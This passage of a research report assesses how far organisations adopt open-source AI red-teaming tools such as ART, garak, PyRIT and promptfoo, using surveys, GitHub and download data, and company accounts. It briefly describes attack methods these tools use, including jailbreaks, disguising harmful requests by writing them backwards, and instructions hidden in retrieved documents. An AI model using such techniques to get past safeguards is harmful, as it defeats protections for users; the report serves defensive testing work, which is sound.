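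Two HackerOne surveys do not show how much AI testing organisations do. *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don’t* reports that almost every organisation had more AI systems than a year earlier, but that "fewer" formally tested most of them, which could mean 10 per cent or 90. An earlier survey, covered in Digitalisation World's *Nearly half of security professionals agree GenAI is their biggest security risk*, found that 68 per cent of respondents thought an outside review was the most effective way to find problems in AI. That question was about opinion rather than practice, and HackerOne sells outside reviews.

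Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) covers confidence, preparedness, incidents and obstacles, but its published results include no figure for adversarial testing. One respondent, a security analyst, said that red teaming had revealed unexpected vulnerabilities, and an outside contributor to the report claimed that companies now run formal red-team exercises.

| Source | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share | What the publisher sells |
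|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromiley | 536 IT and security staff worldwide | uses AI in red team work | 61% | security training; Backslash Security sponsored the survey |
| Bromiley | the same survey, perhaps only part of the sample | assesses or penetration-tests AI as governance work | 30% | as above |
| IANS | 113 CISOs | has tested its AI security | 29% | security research and advice |
| BetaNews, on HiddenLayer's 2024 survey | IT leaders | plans and tests for attacks on AI models | 14% | AI security, including automated red teaming |
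| Pentera | 300 US security leaders | has tools designed to protect AI | 11% | security testing software |
| HackerOne | 303 security leaders | formally tests most of its AI systems | no figure | testing by outside researchers |
| Lakera | 183 people who build, deploy or secure AI | adversarial testing | no figure | AI security products |

### Why the percentages differ

The figures range from 11 to 61 per cent largely because the surveys used different wording. The similarity between 29 and 30 per cent is probably a coincidence, since IANS counted organisations that have tested and SANS counted people who report doing a kind of work. The difference between HiddenLayer's 14 per cent and IANS's 29 per cent is not good evidence that testing doubled, because the two publishers used different words with different groups of people. If the IANS figure comes from all 113 CISOs, its margin of error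 would be about eight points either way even for a random sample.

Survey answers may also depend on the respondent's rank. SANS asked its main sample and a separate group of 57 security leaders the same question about AI risk management. Half of the leaders said they had a formal programme, compared with 36 per cent of the practitioners. With so few leaders, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the gap is real, surveys of CISOs may overstate how much formal testing exists. They could easily understate the use of named tools, however, because an executive who approves a testing budget may not know that the engineers it funds run garak.

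The way these surveys recruited respondents pushes their figures up. Lakera found its respondents through its professional network, industry mailing lists and invitations to players of Gandalf, its online game in which people try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Gandalf players are more likely than most people to test chatbots at work, and Lakera acknowledges that its respondents may lean towards the security-conscious. The SANS sample excludes organisations with no plans for AI, which suits its purpose but means that its percentages do not describe all companies.

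By contrast, commercial interest biases the figures downward, at least in which results companies publicise. HiddenLayer, Pentera and HackerOne sell protection or testing, and low readiness figures help them sell it. HiddenLayer's automated red teaming competes directly with garak and PyRIT, so the company has little reason to ask customers about these free alternatives. The published numbers don't show whether the upward or the downward bias is larger.

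Despite their different samples, the Lakera and Pentera surveys both found that a lack of skills was an obstacle. In Lakera's survey, 39 per cent of respondents named a shortage of skilled staff as a barrier to securing generative AI, and in Pentera's, 50 per cent cited a lack of internal expertise. Neither question was about testing tools, though a shortage of skills would hinder their adoption too.

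### A question that would settle it

None of these published figures concerns a named open-source tool. Boenisch and colleagues came closer in 2021, when they asked about eight named libraries, than any of the later surveys did. The gap extends beyond tools. SANS Institute, announcing another survey, says existing ones measure AI adoption, incidents and policies but rarely show which AI assets organisations protect or who makes the decisions.

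A better survey would ask about one system and name the tools:

> For the machine learning system your team released or updated most recently, which statement best describes how your team has used each item below in the past twelve months?

The items would be ART, Counterfit, garak, PyRIT, promptfoo, any other open-source tool (with a space for its name), scripts written in-house, a commercial product or outside testing firm, and inputs typed by hand. The possible answers would follow the five levels of use:

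- I have not heard of it.
- I know of it, but we have not run it.
- We have tried it.
- We run it when somebody decides to.
- We run it on every release.
- We run it on every release, and a bad result stops the release.
- I don't know.

Asking about one specific system prevents respondents from combining a trial in one department with a required pre-release check in another. Separate items for scripts, commercial products and manual work would distinguish red teaming in general from the use of open-source tools. The survey should also ask respondents who select a commercial product to name it, since it may be built on garak, an open-source tool. Including an invented tool in the list would show how many respondents claim experience they don't have.

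Researchers who need more tool names could start from CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, which evaluates 23 red teaming resources, 18 of them usable directly to run tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found these through people in the red teaming community, so the list may miss tools that companies use without saying so publicly. Space for respondents to add other names would catch some of them.

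The survey should question a developer and a security specialist at each organisation, as Kumar and colleagues did in 2020, and draw organisations at random from a business register instead of a vendor's contacts. It would also need a large sample. If 3 per cent of organisations let one of these tools block a release, a sample of 300 would contain about nine of them, and the estimate could fall between roughly 1 and 5 per cent. Reducing the margin of error to one percentage point either way would take about 1,100 organisations, several times as many as most of these surveys reached.

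## What repository and download data show

The industry surveys reached hundreds of practitioners but included no questions about specific tools by name. Public software records provide plenty of figures on each named tool but almost no information about who uses it. Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can see how often a project changes and how many people work on it. PyPI, the index of Python packages, counts downloads, as does npm, its JavaScript equivalent.

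On GitHub, a repository stores a project's code. A commit is one saved change to the code, and a pull request is a proposed change that the maintainers can accept or reject. An issue is a bug report, question or request. Anyone with an account can star a repository, which takes one click and works like a bookmark.

### Twenty-eight tools, five of them active

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examines the GitHub records of tools, including ART and Counterfit, that test how well a model handles altered or hostile inputs.

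The researchers began with eleven tools from an earlier academic comparison. They drew 43 search terms from the tools' documentation and code, such as "adversarial robustness" and "import art", the code that loads ART. They searched GitHub twice for each term, keeping up to ten of the most-starred Python repositories and up to ten matches inside code. This gave 334 candidates beyond the original eleven. One researcher inspected all of them and a second checked the doubtful cases. They excluded coursework, copies of other projects, code that only reproduced one paper's results, and anything without an approved open-source licence. The remaining 17 candidates brought the list to 28 tools.

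Universities made most of these tools. The study's table lists 20 from academic groups, seven from companies and one from an individual, although the percentages in the text correspond to 22 academic tools and five company tools.

Owotogbe and colleagues then classified the 28 tools by the status of their repositories on 21 January 2026. A repository was archived if its owner had made it read-only. Otherwise, it was active if its main branch had at least one commit in the previous 180 days (since 25 July 2025) and inactive if it had none. Five tools were active, 22 were inactive and one was archived.

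Star counts were a poor guide to which tools were still active. Of the five tools with the most stars (CleverHans, ART, TextAttack, Foolbox and PromptBench), only ART was active. PromptBench, a Microsoft tool for evaluating language models, was the only one archived, though it had gained 1,386 stars in 2023. The other four active tools (SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, LLMart and ASTRA-RL) had 413 stars in total.

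Under the 180-day rule, correcting a typo is enough to make a project active, while finished software that needs few changes can count as inactive. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that an inactive tool may still work. The median inactive repository had no commits in the two years before the count, so at least half of the 22 had been inactive for much longer than 180 days.

The researchers also compared the active and inactive groups on twelve measures of activity and found differences on nine, or six after correcting for the number of comparisons. This adds little because they had sorted the tools by recent commits, which made the active group almost bound to show more commits over two years.

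Much of the maintenance that did happen involved keeping up with other software. The researchers searched issues and pull requests for maintenance-related words and found 320 records that mentioned an API, the interface through which one program calls another, and another 104 that mentioned deprecation, the withdrawal of old features. ART is especially exposed because any of the machine learning packages it supports can change its interface.

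### ART, Counterfit and CleverHans

CleverHans is an academic attack library that dates from 2016. Owotogbe and colleagues recorded very different histories for it, ART and Counterfit.

| | ART | Counterfit | CleverHans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars in total | 5,784 | 904 | 6,402 |
| Stars gained in 2021 | 769 | 454 | 540 |
| Stars gained in 2025 | 837 | 83 | 221 |
| Commits | 13,057 | 64 | 3,203 |
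| Contributors | 109 | 7 | 108 |
| Attacks | 74 | 82 | 18 |
| Year of last commit | 2025 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Status, January 2026 | active | inactive | inactive |

ART's record is typical of a well-staffed software project. IBM transferred it to the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data branch in June 2020, and it reached "graduated" status there in February 2022. It has gained 614 to 843 stars every year since 2019, which is unusually steady for this group.

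ART's 903 closed issues are better evidence of use than its stars, because people who report bugs have nearly always run the software, while those who star a repository may never have installed it. Some of those issues will be the maintainers' own notes, though, and it is hard to tell whether a bug report came from a student or a bank.

Those issues took 173 days to close on average, longer than at any of the other four active projects. CleverHans averaged 80 days. A few very old issues can push up an average. Across all 28 tools, the closed records that mentioned an API took 54 days on average, but half of them closed within five days. ART's typical user may therefore have had an answer in much less than 173 days.

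Counterfit has 82 attacks to ART's 74, but most of them probably come from ART and TextAttack, the libraries it is built on. Half of the stars it gained from 2021 to 2025 came in 2021, its release year, when publicity was at its height. It gained 97, 143, 122 and 83 stars in the years from 2022 to 2025. Microsoft's red team had by then moved on to generative systems and PyRIT, which probably explains much of the decline in new stars. Counterfit's low number of commits is harder to interpret because a company can develop a tool privately and publish the changes in large batches.

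Two sources seem to disagree about when Counterfit last changed. In March 2025 Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects, dated the last change to 4 October 2023. The table by Owotogbe and colleagues gives 2025 as the year of the last commit. They can both be right if somebody made a commit between mid-March and late July 2025, since a later commit would have made the tool active under the 180-day rule. In that case, Counterfit went at least 17 months without a change. Ecosyste.ms listed 24 open issues and no archive flag in March 2025. The repository was still public and not archived in January 2026, but Microsoft had almost stopped changing it.

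CleverHans has the most stars of the 28 tools, but its last commit was in 2023. It still gained 221 stars in 2025.

Commit and contributor counts vary by source. Ecosyste.ms' *Trusted-AI / adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists 9,828 commits by 131 authors for ART, while the table above lists 13,057 commits by 109 contributors. The two sources probably differ in which branches they include and in how they count one person with several email addresses. The gap between ART and Counterfit is far too large for this to matter, but a 20 per cent difference in contributors between two projects would mean little.

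### How long a tool stays active

Owotogbe and colleagues also estimated how long such projects last. A simple average of lifespans would be misleading because the five active projects haven't ended yet. The researchers therefore used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study closes. It estimates S(t), the probability that a project is still active at age t:

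S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The product runs over every age up to t at which at least one project became inactive. At each such age, dᵢ is the number of projects that became inactive and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before. A project that is still active counts towards nᵢ up to its present age and never towards dᵢ.

Owotogbe and colleagues analysed 27 projects, leaving out the archived one, and report a 92.44 per cent chance of a project still being active after one year. The following sequence would give that figure, and something very like it probably occurred in their data. One of the 27 projects becomes inactive, which gives a factor of 26/27. A young project that is still active then reaches its present age and leaves the calculation, so 25 remain. One of those becomes inactive, which gives a factor of 24/25, and 26/27 × 24/25 = 0.9244.

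The paper contains two sets of results, however, and the researchers do not explain why.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until inactive | 40.63 months (3.39 years) | 2.89 years |
| Still active after one year | 92.44% | 85.7% |
| Still active after five years | 30.42% | 25.5% |

The second set of figures is probably left over from an earlier version of the analysis. The two medians differ by half a year, or about 180 days. The study's stated method counts a project as inactive 180 days after its last commit, so the second set appears to use the date of the last commit itself. The figure of 85.7 per cent also equals 24/28, which is what four failures among all 28 tools, including the archived one, would give. Exactly four of the inactive tools had their first and last commits in the same calendar year. The first set follows the stated method and also appears in the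 paper's introduction and conclusion, so it is the better one to quote.

In either set, half of these projects stop changing within about three to three and a half years. The five-year figures are uncertain because few projects were old enough to contribute to them. The typical lifespan of such tools is probably shorter, since the search favoured repositories with many stars and will have missed small projects that were soon abandoned. ART, whose first commit was in 2017, is an exception.

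### The newer tools

The study leaves out garak, PyRIT and promptfoo, so its count of five active tools out of 28 does not cover the tools that companies are now most likely to try on a chatbot. The search covered only Python repositories, and promptfoo's main language is TypeScript. Garak and PyRIT use Python, but their makers describe them as a "vulnerability scanner" and a "risk identification tool", while the search terms came from older tools described in terms of robustness and adversarial attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed tools described in different terms.

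Agent Security Index's comparison page *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) gives more recent star counts, which its publisher read from GitHub on 9 November 2026. Its count for promptfoo is consistent with the 26,800 on Trendshift's *promptfoo/promptfoo* page, which tracks the repository's popularity up to 5 November, and its count for garak is close to the 10,000 on Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak* page.

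| | promptfoo | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, 9 November 2026 | 26,998 | 9,967 | 4,777 |
| Earlier count | 21,987 (June 2026) | 4,420 (May 2025) | 2,478 (May 2025) |
| Latest release | 25 October 2026 | 16 October 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
| Last commit | 9 November 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 |

Promptfoo, Garak and PyRIT would all easily count as active under the 180-day rule. Promptfoo gained about 5,000 stars between June and November 2026, based on the June count from Ecosyste.ms. That is nearly as many as ART had collected in its whole history by January. In the eighteen months after Ecosyste.ms counted them, Garak's stars more than doubled from 4,420 and PyRIT's nearly doubled from 2,478. PyRIT's growth is a little less certain because Microsoft has moved the project to a different GitHub account, and counts from the old and new addresses may not match.

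GitHub stars reflect publicity as well as use. According to Star History's *promptfoo/promptfoo* page, promptfoo reached first place on GitHub's trending list on 10 March 2026. The list shows visitors the repositories attracting the most attention, which brings those repositories more. Promptfoo had 24,300 stars by 17 August, but that count doesn't show how many of the people who starred it used it to test anything.

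The number of contributors is some indication of whether a project could survive the loss of its main sponsor. Promptfoo has 322. For garak, Trendshift gives 99 and HelloGitHub's *Open Source LLMs Vulnerability Scanner* page gives 156, at almost the same number of stars, so the two sites must define a contributor differently. PyRIT had 75 in September 2025, and Ecosyste.ms found academic email addresses for only four of them. Researchers often contribute from personal addresses, so the true number of academics is probably higher, but most of PyRIT's contributors seem to come from outside universities. Many of them may work for Microsoft, so the size of the group is weak evidence of wider adoption.

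### Why downloads are not users

Download counts look closer to real use, because a person has to install a tool to run it. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists 1,904,906 total downloads of ART and 27,716 in the latest 30 days. PyPI counts files sent to computers, not users, and most automated builds start on a fresh computer with nothing installed, so one user can account for many downloads.

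Suppose a company has 20 repositories whose tests use ART, and it builds each one ten times a day. Without a local copy of the package (a cache), every build downloads ART again. That makes 20 × 10 × 30 = 6,000 downloads in 30 days, perhaps for a handful of engineers. Five such companies would produce more downloads than ART's entire monthly count.

Download counts can also understate use. Large firms often keep their own copy of PyPI, called a mirror, for speed or security. A thousand employees might install ART from the mirror while PyPI records a single download. PyPI Stats' *FAQs* explain that the site filters out known mirrors because they are not end users, but PyPI does not count later downloads from those mirrors. Mirrors tend to hide users of popular packages and inflate the counts of obscure ones, which they copy automatically whether or not anyone wants them. PyPI Stats also includes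 downloads by CI tools in all its figures and, according to the site, there is no easy way to separate them. The pepy.tech count includes CI downloads too.

Some downloads happen because another package depends on the one downloaded. Installing Counterfit, for instance, normally installs ART too, and the user may never call ART directly. DepScope (2026), a site that tracks package dependencies, lists 58 for garak, including the client libraries of OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. A team that does a fresh install of garak for each test therefore adds to the download counts of many packages it has no particular interest in.

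In the quarter that pepy.tech covers, more than a third of ART downloads were of older versions. Version 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025 and the latest at the time, made up 62.8 per cent. Some downloads of older versions will be from mirrors making complete copies, but many probably come from build scripts or research projects that specify a fixed version and have not been updated.

Differences between monthly download figures may not reflect changes in use. ClickHouse's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page earlier showed about 33,000 downloads in a month, when the total stood at 1.5 million. The later figure of 27,716, from another site, would be a fall of about 16 per cent, over a period in which ART kept gaining stars at its usual rate. But the two sites may count downloads by mirrors and CI differently, and a single company turning on caching could cause a drop of that size.

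Comparisons between tools are even less reliable. An old copy of Ecosyste.ms' *promptfoo* page shows 207,779 npm downloads in a month, more than seven times ART's monthly figure. Promptfoo then had about 3,000 stars, about half as many as ART has now. The high download count may reflect how people run promptfoo more than how many people use it. Its maker designed it to run in CI, and each CI job downloads the package again unless it uses a cache.

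The same page lists only one dependent repository, meaning a public project whose settings file names promptfoo as a package it needs. This is consistent with the download figure because users can run promptfoo with a single npm command that fetches and starts the package without adding it to any project's settings file. Counts of dependents work best for libraries such as ART, which programmers have to load from other code, and miss most use of command-line tools, including garak.

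Download counts are somewhat better evidence of limited use than of adoption. A repository that builds ten times a day without a cache downloads ART 300 times in 30 days, so ART's 27,716 downloads could cover at most 92 such repositories. An example in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* lists more than 24 million downloads in 30 days for pytest, the standard tool for testing ordinary Python code. That is nearly 900 times ART's count, though the two figures are from different dates. Python developers routinely run pytest in their builds, and nothing in ART's figures suggests that they do the same with ART. Caches and mirrors weaken the limit of 92 repositories, and the limit does not apply to teams that run ART once per release. A few thousand teams could do that every week without exceeding ART's count.

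Owotogbe and colleagues warn that stars, watchers, forks and pull requests "do not directly measure package use, downstream dependence, private deployment, or industrial adoption". But elsewhere they describe CleverHans as "widely adopted through 2025" because of its stars, and they take the 2023 jump in PromptBench's stars as a sign of rapid adoption, although its owner later archived the repository. For future work, they suggest finding public repositories that load one of these tools in their code and working out what each project is for. That would separate a student's coursework from a company's product, at least among companies that publish their code.

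## Named organisations that report using the tools

Stars and download counts don't show who uses a tool, but a company's description of its own testing does. Few companies have given enough detail to show which of the five levels of use they have reached, and most of those companies sell something related to AI testing.

### What toolmakers say about their own use

In 2021, Microsoft's red team used Counterfit to automate techniques from the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks that Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE had published. The team replayed these attacks against Microsoft's production AI services to look for weaknesses. This is level 3 because the team ran the tool repeatedly in its own operations, but not at every release. Microsoft also piloted Counterfit in the development phase, which could have led to level 4. Later that year, it announced an expanded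 Counterfit in *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) but did not report the pilot's results.

Microsoft (2024) announced PyRIT in February 2024 and said that Counterfit still had some value for traditional machine learning. It described PyRIT as "battle-tested" by its red team, which implies repeated use and so level 3. The phrase does not show how often the team ran PyRIT or on which products.

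Microsoft's developers don't necessarily use the same tools as its red team. In *Building an AI Red Teaming Framework*, a Microsoft employee who posts as NelsonKumari (2026) described needing a systematic way to test chatbots for security weaknesses. Manual testing did not scale, and existing tools "didn't fit my workflow", so the developer wrote a framework from scratch that covers eight categories of attack. Microsoft's PyRIT had been public for almost two years by then. One developer's choice is weak evidence of what others at a company of Microsoft's size use.

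IBM describes ART's purpose as supporting internal and external researchers and developers, but this description is not a report of use. NVIDIA develops garak and very probably runs it too, but its role as developer doesn't show how often or on which products.

### The companies quoted at Counterfit's launch

In Microsoft's launch post, Matilda Rhode, a senior cybersecurity researcher at Airbus, welcomed open-source tools and said she wanted to understand where "feature space attacks can be realized in the problem space". The feature space is the set of numbers a model receives, and the problem space is the real object behind them. For example, an attack library may calculate that changing 12 of the 2,000 properties a malware detector measures would make it classify a program as harmless. The attacker must then write a working program with exactly those properties, which can be much harder.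 Rhode's remarks put Airbus at level 1, knowing about the tool.

In December 2021 Microsoft wrote that organisations of all sizes, from startups to governments, had "heavily downloaded and explored" Counterfit. Microsoft did not name the organisations, and exploring a tool counts as level 2.

The same post quotes Jack Molloy, a senior security engineer at Boston Consulting Group, who wrote that his firm already followed best practices "found in this framework". The framework is a risk assessment guide that Microsoft released alongside the Counterfit update. Molloy did not mention Counterfit, so the quote does not show that the firm uses the tool.

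### ASAPP and promptfoo

ASAPP, which sells AI agents for customer service, launched a feature called Continuous Red Teaming in May 2026, built on promptfoo. According to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*, promptfoo automatically tests ASAPP's systems for more than 50 types of vulnerability, and ASAPP tracks the attack success rate for each model update. Automated graders judge the replies.

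Some of ASAPP's tests are specific to customer service. The company checks whether an attacker can coerce a model into making legal or business commitments it has no authority to make. It also hides instructions in documents the system retrieves while answering a question, and tests whether personal information from one customer's session leaks into another's.

If ASAPP measures every model update, it has reached level 4 for those updates. But a chatbot's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the documents it can search and the software it can operate, and ASAPP may change any of these without updating the model. ASAPP did not mention a failure rate that would stop a release, so its account isn't enough to show that it has reached level 5. Its chief information security officer, Khash Kiani, said the company's safety architecture identifies and fixes weaknesses automatically. That is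 a different mechanism from a release gate and a more ambitious claim.

It is also unclear whether ASAPP uses the free, open-source version of Promptfoo or the commercial platform that its maker sells. Help Net Security describes Promptfoo as a security platform for enterprises. If ASAPP is a paying customer, its account is evidence that companies use Promptfoo's technology but weaker evidence that they adopt open-source tools.

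Nobody outside ASAPP has published a check of Kiani's account. The company has an interest in sounding thorough. Kiani addressed his remarks to security chiefs and procurement teams, who decide whether to buy from companies like his. The account may still be true, since a false claim about testing would be risky if a customer asked for the records.

### Companies that publish scanners built on these tools

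Some companies build existing tools into their own and publish the result. SAP's *Smart Threat AI Reporting Scanner (STARS)* is an AI agent that attacks language models on request, through a chat window or a command line. It can run attacks from the open-source projects PyRIT, TextAttack (one of the libraries Counterfit is built on), Promptmap and GPTFuzz. Its targets include models on the user's own machine and on SAP AI Core, the service that provides AI models to SAP's customers.

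SAP's engineers must have run PyRIT at least a few times to connect it to their agent, so SAP has reached level 2. They may well use the STARS scanner on the models in SAP AI Core, since SAP lists that as one of its purposes, but SAP does not describe a testing routine.

0DIN publishes a scanner for organisations that want to test AI systems before deployment. The scanner is a web application built around garak and includes 179 of garak's probes, in 35 vulnerability families. As with SAP, this shows that 0DIN's developers know garak well but doesn't show how many organisations run the scanner.

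In *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tested how well PyRIT supports preparing, executing and reporting attacks on AI agents, and looked for gaps. This is a clear case of level 2. The Alliance did not build PyRIT, so it had less reason than Microsoft to judge it favourably.

### garak inside Red Hat's platform

Red Hat sells Red Hat AI, a platform for running models on a company's own servers or in the cloud. Version 3.4 includes a testing harness that combines garak with technology from Chatterbox Labs, which Red Hat acquired. According to Red Hat's *Building trust through AI red teaming*, one component generates hostile prompts in several categories of harm, the harness uses garak to try increasingly complex jailbreaks on the model, and the platform then evaluates how well a protective filter blocks harmful output.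 A customer can start the whole sequence with a single call to OpenShift AI, one of the platform's products. Red Hat labels the garak harness a technology preview.

According to a feature request in Red Hat's issue tracker, customers could use garak within Red Hat AI only as one step in a larger pipeline, and Red Hat's field teams, security engineers and customers needed to install it separately. Security teams often want to test a model before anyone loads it onto the platform. Data scientists want to run garak from a notebook, an interactive document for code. Customers in regulated industries, whose computers may have no internet connection, want a copy that Red Hat has verified. The request is a business case and doesn't name a customer, but it is decent evidence that some people at Red Hat's customers wanted to use garak more freely than the product allowed.

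Red Hat keeps its own modified copy of garak, with Chatterbox's attacks added, and planned to offer it under the name garak from Red Hat's package index. PyPI's download counts would not include those installations. Two teams that both report using garak could then be running different sets of attacks.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Red Hat AI 3.5 adds safety tools for enterprise AI* that in September 2026 Red Hat added garak scores to the catalogue entries for evaluated models. Red Hat presumably ran garak on those models, which would put the company at level 3 or above for the models it lists. Customers who compare the scores benefit from garak without running it. Derczynski and colleagues had argued against using garak's results as a benchmark in this way.

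Red Hat's educational material is weaker evidence. Red Hat Developer's *EvalHub* (2026) describes a typical enterprise team that might use garak for red teaming and separate programs to test a model's general abilities, document retrieval and speed. The example introduces a product that brings such tools together, so it is useful to Red Hat whether or not many teams work this way. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) describes a hypothetical reader who doesn't know what "jailbroken" means and whose team has just shipped an internal chatbot without scanning it first. Red Hat published this tutorial on 29 September 2026, more than three years after garak first appeared, so the company evidently still expected some readers to have never tested a model this way.

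### PyRIT inside Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft announced in April 2025 that it had integrated PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its cloud platform for building AI applications (*Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent*, 2025). The AI Red Teaming Agent starts with prepared harmful requests, such as a question about how to loot a bank. A model that refuses the plain question may answer a disguised version, so the agent applies PyRIT's techniques, such as writing the question backwards. Microsoft's own evaluators then grade the replies, and the customer gets an attack success rate.

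Microsoft's service is narrower than PyRIT itself. According to its documentation, *AI Red Teaming Agent*, it covers text in four risk categories (hateful and unfair content, sexual content, violence and self-harm). Microsoft says the grading can produce false positives and recommends that customers review results before acting on them. It charges for the evaluations, although the service is built on free software.

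At the launch, Nayan Paul, a managing director at Accenture, said his firm was "looking into" the agent. Accenture builds AI applications for clients and would have good reason to test them, but at that point it was only considering the tool, so it was at level 1. Microsoft extended the service to AI agents in November 2025 and still described it as a public preview (Microsoft, 2025). The documentation continues to warn against using preview features for production workloads, which alone might stop a cautious company from relying on them as a release gate.

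Microsoft also wrote at the launch that evaluation was becoming standard practice among its customers. It cited a survey by MIT Technology Review Insights in which 54 per cent of businesses evaluated generative models manually and 26 per cent were beginning to use automated methods or used them consistently. These figures cover evaluation of any kind, including accuracy checks, so they don't show how many businesses test their own systems by attacking them.

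### Using a tool without knowing its name

A customer of either platform can run an open-source tool without seeing its name. AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk by Kanazawa, a Microsoft speaker, describes Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent as a hosted version of PyRIT, wrapped so that application developers don't have to assemble the red teaming workflow themselves. The code in Microsoft's basic example of the agent sets a target and three levels of difficulty but doesn't mention PyRIT.

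If a developer at a bank ran this agent before each release and a researcher asked whether the bank uses PyRIT, the developer might honestly say no, or say that the bank uses a Microsoft product. The developer would be at level 4 for the service and below level 1 for PyRIT, the tool inside it. The five-level scale handles this case poorly because it assumes that people learn a tool's name before they run it.

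Indirect use also makes download counts harder to interpret. A developer who runs the agent locally may download PyRIT from PyPI during installation, but if Microsoft runs the scan on its own servers, thousands of customers might together produce only a handful of downloads. Download counts could therefore miss the same users as a survey question that asks about PyRIT by name.

The effect of these features depends on how many customers turn them on, and Red Hat and Microsoft have not given numbers in any of these announcements. Offering a test to every customer of a large platform greatly widens access, but customers who don't know they need the test may ignore it.

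### US defence programmes

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a programme on attacks against machine learning called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception). According to DARPA (2021), researchers from IBM, Google Research, MITRE, the University of Chicago and the contractor Two Six Technologies produced a virtual testbed and a toolbox for the programme. The toolbox was very probably ART, given IBM's part in the work. Bruce Draper, who led the programme, wanted to help researchers test their defences. He compared it to cryptography, which has improved by being open to attack.

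GARD is therefore evidence that the government supported tools like ART and that researchers used them, but it doesn't show that military staff were testing the systems they operate.

IBM later worked with the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to build HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. According to a page about a presentation at *DATAWorks*, HEART's intended uses include drones and surveillance. HEART is part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of the department's tools for testing and evaluating AI.

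IBM's changes to ART suggest what test engineers found inconvenient about it, or at least what IBM expected them to find inconvenient. ART offers a very large choice of attacks, and HEART keeps a selected subset. HEART follows MAITE, a set of shared conventions that lets JATIC tools work together, and records information about each assessment so that others can judge its quality. It also has a graphical application for users who write little code.

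The department presumably intended to use HEART, since it helped to build this version of ART for its own engineers. The HEART package page describes support for testing models for defence purposes, but neither it nor IBM's page identifies a programme whose use of the tool would establish a level of adoption, such as a drone programme that ran HEART on each new image classifier. Defence testing is often secret, so the lack of an example is weak evidence that nobody uses it.

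### The statements side by side

The levels in the table are the highest that each published account supports. Actual use may be higher.

| Organisation | Tool | Level of use | Source | Interest of the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's red team | Counterfit | 3, from time to time (2021) | Microsoft | made the tool |
| Microsoft's red team | PyRIT | 3, from time to time | Microsoft | made the tool |
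| ASAPP | promptfoo, perhaps the paid version | 4, for each model update | Help Net Security | sells the systems it tests |
| Red Hat | garak | 3, probably, for models in its catalogue | Mitchell | sells a platform that includes garak |
| SAP | PyRIT, inside STARS | 2, has tried it | SAP | publishes the scanner |
| 0DIN | garak, inside its scanner | 2, has tried it | 0DIN | publishes the scanner |
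| Cloud Security Alliance | PyRIT | 2, has tried it | Cloud Security Alliance | did not make the tool |
| Airbus | Counterfit | 1, knows it | Microsoft | quoted by the toolmaker |
| Accenture | PyRIT, inside Microsoft's agent | 1, knows the agent | Microsoft | quoted by the toolmaker; builds AI for clients |
| US Defense Department | ART, through HEART | not established | HEART | IBM made ART and HEART |

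ASAPP is the only organisation at level 4, and none reaches level 5. The table probably understates use by companies that don't sell AI products or security. ASAPP can win customers by announcing that it runs garak before every release, but a hospital that does the same gains little by announcing it and may worry about attracting attackers.

### OpenAI's purchase of promptfoo

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to acquire Promptfoo, the tool's maker. OpenAI planned to put the technology into Frontier, its platform for building and running AI agents in companies, and said it would continue to develop the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, also promised that promptfoo would remain open source and keep supporting models from a range of providers.

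Promptfoo uses the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute the code. OpenAI could stop publishing new versions, but it could not take back those already released. By 9 November, Agent Security Index described promptfoo as part of OpenAI, still under the MIT licence and with a free edition limited to 10,000 probes a month. If a probe is one attack on the target, a run with ten attacks for each of 50 vulnerability types uses 500 probes, so the free edition allows 20 runs a month. That would be enough for a team that tests each weekly release, but not for one that wants to run the full set at every code change.

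OpenAI, promptfoo's new owner, also makes some of the models that promptfoo tests. A company that buys its models from one of OpenAI's competitors may hesitate to depend on promptfoo, even though the published code shows how each test works. The founders have promised to support other providers.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that more than 25 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, trust Promptfoo's tools. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in theirs that teams at more than 25 per cent of these companies rely on Promptfoo, that more than 350,000 developers have used it and that 130,000 are active each month. OpenAI very likely got its percentage from Promptfoo, so the two announcements amount to one source for that figure.

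A quarter of the Fortune 500 is at least 125 companies, but The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, reporting the same acquisition, gave the number as 30-plus, about 6 per cent. It also counted 125,000 developers, which is close to the founders' monthly figure, so the outlet may have been counting active users. The lower company count might be out of date or include only paying customers. Without a definition, nobody outside Promptfoo can tell which number to use.

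Even the larger number would be weak evidence of security testing. Developers also use promptfoo for ordinary quality checks, such as whether a new prompt gives better answers than the old one, and those who use it only for this may never run an attack. A company with 100,000 employees would count if just one team used the tool. Even if all 125 companies run attacks with promptfoo, they could be at any level from 2 to 5.

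### CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Dreadnode

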